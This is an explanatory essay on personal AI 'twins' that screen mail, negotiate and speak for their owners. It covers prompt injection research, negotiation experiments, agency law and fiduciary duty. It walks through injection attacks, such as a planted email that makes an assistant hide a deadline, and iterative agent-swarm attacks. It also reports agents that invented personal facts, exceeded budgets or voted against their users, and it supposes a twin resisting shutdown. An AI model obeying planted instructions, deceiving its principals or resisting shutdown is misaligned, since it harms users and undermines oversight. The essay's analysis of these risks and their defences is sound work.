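| | Blocked | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Scams (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Genuine messages (9,900) | 99 | 9,801 |

Although the screen sounds 99% accurate, half of what it blocks is genuine. If Lena gets 30 messages a day, she loses about two real ones a week. In general, if a share *p* of messages are scams, and the screen catches a share *c* of them and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of blocked messages that are scams is

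*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If only one in every 1,000 messages is a scam, the share of blocked messages that are scams falls from 50% to 9% with the same screen. Reducing the number of genuine messages lost from 99 to about 10 would require a screen that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of genuine mail.

The 99 are unlikely to be a random sample of Lena's mail. Newsletters and receipts look routine, so a screen will usually let them through. A message is more likely to look suspicious if it comes from an unfamiliar address after a long silence and asks for something urgently, as a message from an old friend in trouble may.

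Blocking is therefore worthwhile only when a missed scam would do much more harm than a lost message. Suppose the twin estimates that her brother's request is equally likely to be real or fake, and that she would fall for a fake one time in five, losing 2,000 euros. Showing her the message then carries an expected loss of 200 euros (0.5 × 0.2 × 2,000). Blocking it carries an expected loss of half the harm from missing a real plea. The twin should let the message through, preferably with a warning, unless she values that harm at less than 400 euros.

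Lena will rarely find out about the genuine messages she has lost. She may notice a scam that gets through, especially if it costs her money, but a blocked friend will often assume that she is busy or doesn't want to reply. Gwern once couldn't reach his great-aunt because her daughter was screening her calls. He only wanted to borrow her driveway. He learned why he couldn't get through by ringing the daughter, but a caller without her number might have given up.

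The twin doesn't learn from these mistakes either, because Lena can't correct a decision she hasn't seen. It could show her a few blocked messages each month, chosen at random. If half the blocked messages were genuine, a sample of ten would contain only scams about one time in a thousand, so she would soon notice the mistakes. The twin could also tell senders when it holds their messages, so that a friend would know to phone, but scammers would get the same notice.

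### How a true summary can mislead

Blocking messages is the most obvious way to keep something from Lena, but her twin could also leave details out of her morning briefing. It might tell her that her brother has asked to borrow 2,000 euros, but not that he began by apologising for the spring. It might mention three flats in her street that cost more than 1,520 euros a month and omit five that cost less. Every statement would be correct, so checking the facts wouldn't expose the omissions.

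Forethought calls tools "fallen angels" if they constrain or manipulate people's choices instead of informing them. A provider could have commercial reasons to build one, but a screen can have the same effect without bad intent. If Lena praises short briefings, the twin may learn to cut whatever takes longest to explain, such as an apology. Links to the original messages and a list of omissions would help, but Lena would still have to open them, and she wanted a briefing because she didn't have time to read everything.

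### Why strangers can give the twin orders

An outsider may also change the briefing. Lena's twin has to read strangers' messages to screen them, so anyone who knows her address can attempt a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI agent treat it as an instruction. The attack is possible because the model receives Lena's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Developers insert labels to mark who wrote each part, but the model may not give them enough weight. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which suggests that a passage's style influences models more than its label does.

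Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority that the attacker lacks, and he tricks it into using that authority for him. A burglar doesn't need a key if he can persuade the letting agent, who has keys to every flat, to open Lena's door.

The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages. A stranger could then email Lena's twin instructions to look up her bank details and send them to him. The twin would have little to leak if it had no access to private data, and it couldn't pass the data on if it were unable to send messages. Outsiders would have no easy way to instruct it if it never read their text.

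A screen has to read strangers' messages, and it judges them better if it knows Lena well, so the safest power to remove is the power to send. The part of the twin that reads incoming mail would have no way to write to anyone but her. Even then, an instruction planted in a message could still cause it to leave something out of her briefing.

Attackers have shown that they can make an assistant hide important messages from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In the paper's example of a successful attack, the assistant does both, and the user receives an ordinary-looking summary. Agents usually keep a log of their actions,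 but the researchers point out that these logs are too long and complicated for most people to check.

### How often the attacks succeed

That test was one of 41 in a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every test, also keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could see the conversation they were interrupting, which a stranger writing to Lena couldn't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one chance. But a low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an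 attacker who made 320 attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that the success rate was low partly because the attacks were old. They set sixteen AI agents to attack each target together. The agents shared notes, saw how close each attempt had come and revised it, up to 320 times per scenario. The attacks in the 100 scenarios had harmless goals. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the user's agent record some blood-pressure readings.

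The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the test.

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
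| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Real products should do better. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google adds around its Gemini models, and a model that would have refused to send someone's passwords might still record a blood-pressure reading. In a separate test with Google's defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 attempts on each. A stranger who emails Lena also doesn't see how close his attack came to working, but if her twin runs on the same model as everybody else's, he can practise on his own account.

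Gwern expects twins to keep pace with attackers through regular upgrades and an advantage he thinks defenders have. The results partly support him, since Argon was much harder to fool than the smaller Gemini models and resisted practically all of their attacks within 150 attempts. But upgrades help attackers too, and when Argon was both attacker and target, the attack still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, also found that more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant.

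Neither Kurakin's team nor the competition attacked a consumer product such as Muse. Meta has trained Muse to resist prompt injection, but Hindustan Times reports that some security researchers think it is still vulnerable.

### What the defences can do

One kind of defence trains the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Another uses a separate program to detect attacks before they reach the model. Both can seem more effective than they are when researchers test them only against a fixed list of attacks. Kurakin and colleagues recount that in 2025 Milad Nasr and others revised their attacks after seeing how twelve published defences responded, and raised the attacks' success rate from nearly zero to over 90%.

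*INFUSE* found that detectors built for chatbot conversations did poorly on attacks hidden in an agent's surroundings. The most effective single defence it tested was giving the agent firmer instructions about what to ignore, but the effect on the agent's usefulness varied between models. Agents also rarely refused a planted instruction openly, so Lena shouldn't expect her twin to tell her each time someone tries to manipulate it.

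The most promising approach limits what the agent can do even if an attack fools it. In *IterInject* (2026), attackers succeeded 47.8% of the time against a DeepSeek model with no added defence. A tool filter, which restricts the agent to the tools it needs for the user's task, cut this to 0.4%. If Lena asks her twin to find a train, it can search timetables but can't open her bank account, even if a website contains instructions to do so.

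This helps less with screening, because the twin needs to mark messages as read and write summaries, and those abilities are enough for an attacker to hide a deadline. Lena could have ordinary software, with no language model in it, list every new message from her landlord, her doctor and her family. A planted instruction couldn't remove anything from that list, but the list would leave out a job offer from a stranger.

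### Does knowing its owner protect a twin?

Gwern thinks a twin would be much harder to fool than an assistant, because it would know who it is and read planted instructions as mere data, the way Lena reads a phishing email. He says that trying to fix a general chatbot by adding instructions only moves the attacks elsewhere. His view of the twin is plausible for absurd requests, such as one to send Lena's passwords abroad.

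Another possible advantage of a personal model is that an attacker can't open an account and practise on a copy of Lena, though he could practise on similar models. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

The main objection is that giving the twin a personal character may only change which false stories fool it. A stranger can give the twin a false reason to think Lena would want something, or pretend that the request comes from her, rather than order it to do something she would never do. Gwern's comparison with phishing also supports this objection, because people do believe some phishing emails. Gwern's great-aunt knew who she was and still stopped trusting herself with the phone.

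Some test results fit this objection. In *IterInject*, attacks succeeded more often in banking and workplace chat than in travel booking, probably because the attackers' goals there looked more like ordinary requests. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was a better attacker than weaker models partly because it could make the planted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. Knowing Lena well would help a twin reject strange requests, but it might not help the twin detect a false request that suits her.

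Personal training could create a new weakness. If models identify who is speaking partly by style, a twin trained on Lena's writing might trust any text that sounds like her too much, and an attacker could use her old posts to imitate her. The choice of model also matters. Gwern plans to build his prototype on an off-the-shelf model with fewer than 100 billion parameters because he needs to be able to retrain it. The three models in Kurakin's test that anyone can download and retrain were among the easiest to fool, so a twin would have to gain a lot from its personality to make up for that.

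None of these experiments compared a twin with an assistant, so the dispute remains open. A fair test would use two copies of one model, one trained on a person's writing and the other given the same writing as notes. The attackers should be able to revise their attempts and read whatever the owner has published. The owner should also send both copies some unusual but genuine requests, because a twin that refused everything out of character would do well against attackers but would also refuse Lena when she really wanted to send money to a stranger abroad.

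## Bargaining, buying and speaking in the owner's name

A twin that only reads Lena's mail can mislead her, but it can't promise anything to anyone else. Once it also replies to her landlord, it can overpay or agree to terms she then has to keep.

### The lease, step by step

Suppose the landlord mentions that a two-bedroom flat in the same building is coming free, without naming a price. Lena would pay up to 2,000 euros a month for it if she had a lodger in the second room. The landlord would accept 1,700, and he has his own agent to negotiate for him.

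Lena begins by setting her twin's authority. Besides a maximum rent, she has to decide how long the lease may run, whether the twin may promise a moving date, and whether it may accept an offer or only discuss one. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend tying each permission to one purpose and letting the owner inspect and withdraw it. They would also require a separate permission before a twin that drafts emails can accept contracts.

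The two agents then exchange offers. Any rent between 1,700 and 2,000 euros suits both sides better than no deal, so they are bargaining over 300 euros a month. If *s* is the least the landlord would accept, *b* is the most Lena would pay, and *θ* is the share of the difference that goes to him, then

rent = *s* + *θ*(*b* − *s*)

Evenly splitting the difference between the two limits gives a rent of 1,850 euros. If the landlord's agent learns Lena's limit and her twin doesn't learn the landlord's, the agent can hold out for just under 2,000, because she would still rather pay that than lose the flat. She could then pay up to 150 euros more a month, or 1,800 a year. If the agent had a smaller advantage and won 60% of the difference instead of half, Lena would pay an extra 360 euros a year.

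It makes sense to let the twin negotiate but leave the final acceptance to Lena. A clumsy remark during the negotiation may weaken her position, but an acceptance can commit her for a year or more. She may lose a flat to someone who answers first while the twin waits for her decision. The delay may also help her, since human negotiators often gain time by saying they have to ask their client.

### Agents with a secret to keep

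Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a negotiation much like this one. They had nine language models bargain over 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer's agent was also given its budget, and the seller's agent an estimate of the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price, and the agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

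The researchers told the buyers not to reveal their budget unless they had to, but many readily revealed it when the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted without objecting. The stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, never paid more than the retail price.

Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less well. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But Zhu and colleagues also saw well-funded buyers accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within their budget, although they were told to get the lowest price they could. A twin that can see Lena's bank balance might do the same.

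Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the budget in 11.8% of cases, and even those running on GPT-4.1 did so in 2.2%. So the software around the model should enforce the spending limit, as well as the rule about asking first.

With a divided twin like AirGapAgent, Lena could give the part that writes to the landlord a limit of 1,800 euros instead of her true limit, and have it check with her if it can't get the flat for that. If the landlord wouldn't go below 1,850, Lena would have to answer one more question, which is worth doing to protect up to 1,800 euros a year.

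### Shopping in a crowded market

The lease has one counterparty, but a twin looking for a flat across the city might deal with hundreds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study this. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of them was worth nothing. Otherwise, the customer's gain was the value of the order minus its price.

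When given the three businesses that fitted best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. When the list grew from three results to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

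The agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was about 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the mildest case they report. In such a market, a business gains more from a faster reply than from a better offer. Lena's twin might take a mediocre flat because the owner's agent answered within a second, before the owner of a better one had replied. The software around the twin could block any acceptance until a set time or until several offers had arrived.

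These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. But the landlord's agent will improve too, so Lena's rent will depend most on how capable her agent is relative to the landlord's.

### Better models and unnoticed losses

Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of having the weaker agent. Their fair baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself, and they then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. An extra 2% on a monthly rent of 1,850 euros would cost Lena 444 euros a year. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing, and because the averages are in dollars, a house affects them far more than a phone does.

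That study used real products, but nobody was buying them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which goods changed hands. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a budget of $100 and spent under ten minutes telling Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week on the office's messaging system. The owners couldn't intervene or approve a deal, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

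The company also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

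Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the gap came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. It sells both models and charges more for the better one, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding agrees with what Zhu's team found using other companies' models.

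People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but a real preference for Opus can't be ruled out. The sums were also small, and someone clearing out a cupboard may not care about $3.

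Still, these participants were unusually well placed to notice, because they saw their results from all four markets before ranking them. Lena would see one rent and have nothing to compare it with. As MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out, a customer who is happy with the price can't tell whether her agent found the best offer. Lena could ask a second agent, built on another company's model, to look for comparable flats before she signs. This would catch a rent far above the market, but probably not a loss of 2%.

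### The case for cheap bargaining

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) makes the economic case for letting agents do all this. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts, largely determine how people organise economic activity. Those costs are mostly human labour, and agents could do much of that work cheaply. People would then make deals that weren't previously worth the trouble.

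Lena hates haggling, so without a twin she might never ask about the larger flat. She and the landlord would miss out on 300 euros a month between them, or 3,600 a year. If their agents reach a deal, both gain, even if hers is the weaker negotiator. At a rent of 1,950 euros, she does worse than with an even split but is still 50 euros a month better off than without the flat. Shahidi and colleagues also point out that some people negotiate for a living while others do so once a decade, and that an agent could give everyone the experience of a frequent trader. Tenants would gain more from this than landlords, who have more practice.

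But when both sides are sure to make a deal, a better agent only changes how they split the 300 euros. Suppose a stronger model costs 50 euros a month and moves the rent by 60 euros in its user's favour. If Lena alone upgrades, she gains 10 euros and the landlord loses 60. He then upgrades too, since losing 50 is better than losing 60. The rent returns to where it started, but each of them now pays 50 euros a month. Shahidi and colleagues accept that people can adopt agents for sensible reasons and still end up with a poor result overall.

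They also expect congestion, because when sending an application takes no effort, a landlord may receive hundreds from people who have barely looked at the flat. Sellers may respond to agents that compare prices by making prices harder to compare, for instance by moving part of the rent into fees. Agents also suit some tasks better than others. A person selling a home mainly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about many things, such as the commute, the neighbours and the layout, and small errors about each can add up to a bad choice. On this reasoning, Lena should trust her twin to sell her sofa before she trusts it to choose her flat. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would gain overall.

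The gains also depend on who has agents and how many. A company with 5,000 flats could learn from each negotiation which openings work on tenants, whereas Lena's twin may negotiate one lease every few years. A better twin would narrow the gap with the landlord but wouldn't give her the company's experience. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that a firm which uses thousands of agents to negotiate, persuade or litigate has increased its power as well as its productivity. They want limits on such use in areas such as employment and public services, along with wider access to useful twins.

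### What a twin's message means

A twin that bargains also speaks for its owner. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish between a message the owner signs, a message labelled as coming from her twin, and a message the twin drafted and she approved. Readers can draw different conclusions from each, even though the wording may be the same. If Lena tells her brother that she is glad he wrote, he learns how she feels, but if her twin says so without asking her, he learns only what a model predicts she would say.

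The paper describes several gaps that can arise when a twin writes as its owner. The source gap is that the recipient may not know who wrote the message. The authorisation gap is that a message can fall within the permission the owner gave but go beyond what she would have endorsed. Lena, for example, may have told the twin to handle family messages without imagining that it would turn down a loan. The interpretation gap is that the recipient treats the twin's choices as the owner's. Lena's brother might think she is being cold when the twin has only kept its reply short. The liability gap is that the provider and the owner may blame each other for any harm.

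A label closes the source gap but does less to close the others. Lena's brother would know that a twin had turned him down, but not whether she agreed. He might also be more hurt by an answer from software than by no answer.

The twin may invent facts about its owner. In the trial at Anthropic, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when one of them apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on an invented move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human on the internet instead of acting as somebody's agent. The outing went ahead and nobody was harmed. But if Lena's twin invented a rival offer or a higher salary while negotiating with her landlord, it would be lying in her name.

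Andersson and Elmqvist's rule that a stand-in must never impersonate the person or commit her to anything would avoid these problems, though it is based on design discussions, not experiments. They argue that colleagues can't learn when to trust a stand-in because they can't find out when it is wrong. They want the agent to show whether it is passing on something the person wrote or inferring what she might think, and to cite the document where it can. A twin could then tell the landlord that Lena had asked for a two-year lease in her email of 3 May, and mark everything else as a guess.

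Their rule suits Lena's brother, who wants to know what his sister thinks. Applying it to the dentist would rule out much of what makes a twin useful, because the receptionist only needs to know whether Lena will turn up on Thursday. The lease is somewhere in between. The landlord needs to know whether the twin's agreement binds Lena, but not how she feels.

### When the owner is bound

Someone who appoints a human agent is generally bound by the agreements the agent makes within his authority. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that this authority covers the agent's instructions and whatever he reasonably understands to be necessary to carry them out. In their example, a person asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail for no more than $100. The agent may choose a $95 service over a $75 one if he has reason to think it more reliable. If he spends $150, he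 may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

A twin has no money to pay with, and it can't consent to act for anyone, so in law it isn't an agent in this sense. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, electronic agents can still form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In those states, Lena couldn't escape a deal just by showing that she had never read it.

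The outcome is less clear when the twin exceeds its limit. Suppose Lena authorises it to go up to 1,850 euros, and it agrees to 1,950. If the landlord knew about the limit, he would have a weak claim. But if Lena had told him that her twin handles everything to do with the flat, American courts might hold her to the deal under the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects people who reasonably rely on what the principal has led them to believe. She could also be bound if she accepted the deal afterwards, such as by moving in and paying the higher rent once she knew about it. Courts developed these rules for human agents, and other countries have their own versions.

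In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. That case concerned misleading information from a business, so it doesn't settle what a tenant owes when her own twin makes a mistake.

Riedl and Desai note that agency law also protects the other party, who needs to know whom he is dealing with to decide whether to do business at all. Lena could therefore have the twin state in its first message that it is software negotiating for her, and that only she can accept an offer. The landlord would then have little reason to treat the twin's agreement as hers. But if she regularly let the twin's agreements stand, he could reasonably start to rely on them.

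### Shops that turn agents away

The other side can also refuse to deal with a twin. Amazon and the restaurant-booking service Resy refuse outside agents, while Walmart lets them in. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser could shop for customers. Amazon said that such agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to exclude them, and that Perplexity's agent put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should be allowed to do whatever the customer may do. Resy has long fought bots that take scarce tables for resale. Walmart announced in October 2025 that people would be able to buy its goods through ChatGPT, and presented this as an improvement on using a search bar and scrolling through a long list.

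Amazon has a fair point about disguise, since a shop can't judge what it is dealing with if the agent poses as a person. But Amazon also sells advertising that an agent might ignore and has its own shopping assistant, so security isn't its only interest. Resy's concern is harder to dismiss. Lena's twin wouldn't resell a table, but if 10,000 twins checked for the same table every minute, people without twins would hardly ever get it.

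Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom worked for Amazon when they wrote their chapter, expect platforms' decisions about rival agents to affect both competition and who gets the gains. For Lena, this means her twin can find the best price only among the shops that admit it, so it should tell her which shops it couldn't check.

### Sending a twin to deliberate

Some people would let agents represent them in politics too. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents discuss political and other questions for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins discussions at intervals she sets, if it judges that it knows her well enough, and writes an opinion on her behalf. The agents also propose statements that the group might support, and each agent ranks them all. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, which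 compares every pair of statements by how many agents prefer one to the other. When somebody adds a statement later, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents return, so an agent's ranking can briefly include a statement the agent has never read.

By May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

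Low and colleagues suggest that the opinions may reflect the model's own view instead of the user's. This fits the earlier finding that simulated people tend to answer like the underlying model does when it has no information about them. But only 33 of the opinions followed an interview on the topic, and the people who completed one may have had more unusual views to begin with. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree.

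Users could have settled the matter by correcting their agents. They could edit anything an agent had written, and a weekly email pointed them to the contribution that seemed most likely to misrepresent them. But of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A correction changes only what the agent writes in future, so a user whose agent had misstated her view in 20 discussions would have to find and fix each one herself.

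The site's winning statements did well on a test of whether participants would recognise them as their own, but language models judged this from the agents' notes and opinions. If an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that matched the misunderstanding would have passed. The statements that scored highest for recognisability were also fairly vague. Statements from a model prompted to be specific gave policymakers more to act on, but were less reliably recognisable to the agents.

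In a class taught by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, one agent voted against its user. A wrong vote is harder to correct than an opinion posted on a website, because a vote usually can't be changed once the count is over. Lena would also be less likely to discover a wrong vote than a bad lease, because one vote rarely changes the result and no monthly bill would remind her of it.

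## What loyalty requires, and who owes it

Because a twin can't pay damages or lose a licence, anyone who wants it to be a fiduciary has to name a person or company that would answer for it.

### Why the software can't owe the duty itself

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) notes that an agent in American law must be able to hold rights and obligations, which a twin can't. A legislature could give software that status, but this would achieve little, because the usual ways of keeping agents honest depend on what people want and fear.

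A seller can pay an estate agent a share of the price so that the agent earns more when the seller does, but a bonus doesn't motivate a twin. A developer could train the twin to care about its own money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that incentives address motivation, while an AI agent often fails because it can't do the task. For example, a twin that misreads a clause in a lease needs better training.

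Monitoring a twin is even harder than monitoring a human expert, because it works faster than anyone can follow. Lena could use a second AI agent to monitor the first, but Kolt warns that the second agent can fail in the same ways, and that failures may do more damage once people trust the arrangement. Software keeps better records than people do, and its developers know how they built and trained it, but that knowledge helps the developers more than it helps Lena.

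Penalties have a similar problem. Lena can dismiss the twin, but fines and disgrace won't deter it. A twin that valued its own freedom might also try to stop her from switching it off. The company behind the twin does care about money and its reputation, so it makes sense to penalize the company instead.

### Who could answer for the twin

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer owes fiduciary duties directly to the user. He uses "developer" for whoever controls the system, so the duties follow control. If one company trains the model and another decides what the twin remembers and when it intervenes, each answers for its own decisions. Erickson also puts the responsibility on the companies that design and deploy conversational agents, in reply to the objection that a tool, such as a hammer, can't have duties.

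Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, start with people and firms that are already fiduciaries. A lawyer who deals with her clients through an AI system still owes them loyalty and care, so she needs a system that lets her meet those duties. This approach has the firmest legal basis of the proposals, because the duty exists before anyone installs the software. It would cover a twin that Lena's lawyer ran for her, but it would cover one from a technology company only if a court or legislature first decided that the company is a fiduciary.

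Aguirre and colleagues instead treat loyalty as a quality of the product. They say designers should limit and disclose conflicts of interest, and let users or auditors see what goals the system pursues. Preferably, users could also adjust its priorities, such as how it weighs price against privacy. A company could do all this without a new law, and might win customers. But Aguirre and colleagues doubt that competition would be enough, since people often choose what is cheap or easy to use. A company that built a loyal twin voluntarily could also make it less loyal in the next update, so Lena needs both a loyal design and a company with a duty to provide it.

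### How a product can amount to a promise

Lange begins with discretion, vulnerability and reliance, the features that make a trustee a fiduciary. The developer has discretion because it chooses how the twin behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Lena is vulnerable to those choices because she can't inspect the training data or check whose interests the twin serves. Her reliance grows as she tells the twin more and adjusts it to suit her.

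These features aren't enough to make someone a fiduciary. An employer also has discretion over matters central to its workers' lives, but isn't normally their fiduciary. According to Lange, a fiduciary has also undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest, and that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. A trustee does this by accepting a trust, but a developer may never say it will act in the user's interest, and its terms of service may deny any such commitment. Lange argues that the product's design implies the undertaking, because a product that seems attentive, constant and concerned for its user invites her to rely on it. He says fiduciary law typically recognises such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them.

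He gives three signs of a strong undertaking: the product's purpose, how much personal information it invites, and how long people are meant to use it. Once a product passes the threshold, all the fiduciary duties apply, but they are stricter for a companion than for an office tool. He thinks a general-purpose assistant passes if someone uses it for months, gives it standing instructions and trusts it with personal information. A twin would pass easily, especially if its maker advertised it as the owner's "other self", as OpenAI does with Dots.

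The undertaking is the most disputable step in Lange's argument. A company could make its twin colder and have it start each briefing by saying who runs it. The argument would then support a weaker duty, although Lena might be just as exposed. There is also an older dispute about where fiduciary duties come from. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel regard them as terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over everything. On that view, a clear enough contract could presumably replace them. Lange doesn't try to settle this dispute, but his argument works only if a contract's small print can't remove the duties.

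### Loyalty, care, candour and good faith

Loyalty requires the developer to act in the user's interests and not put its own interests or anyone else's first. Lange accepts that companies need to make money. One of his requirements is that they separate the teams responsible for keeping users engaged from the teams that decide how the system treats users.

Whether the company has a conflict of interest depends partly on what it measures. If it trains Lena's twin on whether its decisions benefited her, there is no conflict. If it trains the twin on her satisfaction, the measure is imperfect, and Lange treats this at first as a failure of care. It becomes disloyalty if the company knows that the measure rewards flattery but keeps it because correcting it would reduce use. If the company trains the twin on whether Lena keeps coming back, its own interest is part of the training target.

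The duty of care requires informed judgement, so the company has to look for harm that users can't see. Lena might not notice that her twin keeps postponing the dentist, but a company with a million users could notice that thousands of them had stopped having check-ups. Lange argues that a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look for it breaches the duty, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm.

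This conflicts with privacy. If Lena's record is stored on attested hardware that the provider can't read, the provider can't search it for missed check-ups. Lange would accept this if the company chose the design to protect her, but not if it chose the design to avoid finding out. But a company that wanted to avoid finding out can easily write down that it was protecting her. He therefore wants outside reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer, who can see its monitoring systems and cost estimates and publish what they find.

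Candour requires the company to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, at the start and later. Before it replaces the model behind Lena's twin, for example, it should tell her what will change and why, and give her time to leave with her history. A warning isn't always enough. If the company tells her when she signs up that the twin tends to agree with people, she will probably forget, or assume that today's compliment is sincere. Lange concludes that the twin itself has to stop flattering her.

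Good faith concerns the reasons for using power. Lange describes a trustee who invests competently and profitably but exceeds her authority by choosing investments to suit her own ideology. Similarly, a developer might update an assistant to challenge people more often because it thinks this is good for them. Even if the developer announced the change and expected to lose money on it, users who had set the assistant up differently could object that they never agreed to the developer's idea of how they should live. Lange would require the developer to review and record its reasons for such a change, and to consider leaving users a choice. He makes exceptions for legal compliance, preventing abuse and protecting children or third parties, provided these are the developer's real reasons.

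His example is awkward because a fix for flattery might look the same. One update could correct a known fault, as loyalty requires, and also impose the company's preference for blunt advice. An optional setting would help by letting owners decide how blunt the advice should be, but it is less clear that they should be able to switch the flattery back on.

### Eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop

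Riedl and Desai give an example of a conflict of interest. A user asks an AI agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user pays less than her limit and never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

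Lange applies a three-part rule from fiduciary law. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from affecting the fiduciary's judgement. If that is impossible too, it must stop the activity. In the shopping example, the company could refuse such deals. If it kept them, it would have to make sure they couldn't influence which offers the agent found or chose. If it couldn't ensure this, it would have to stop buying things for people.

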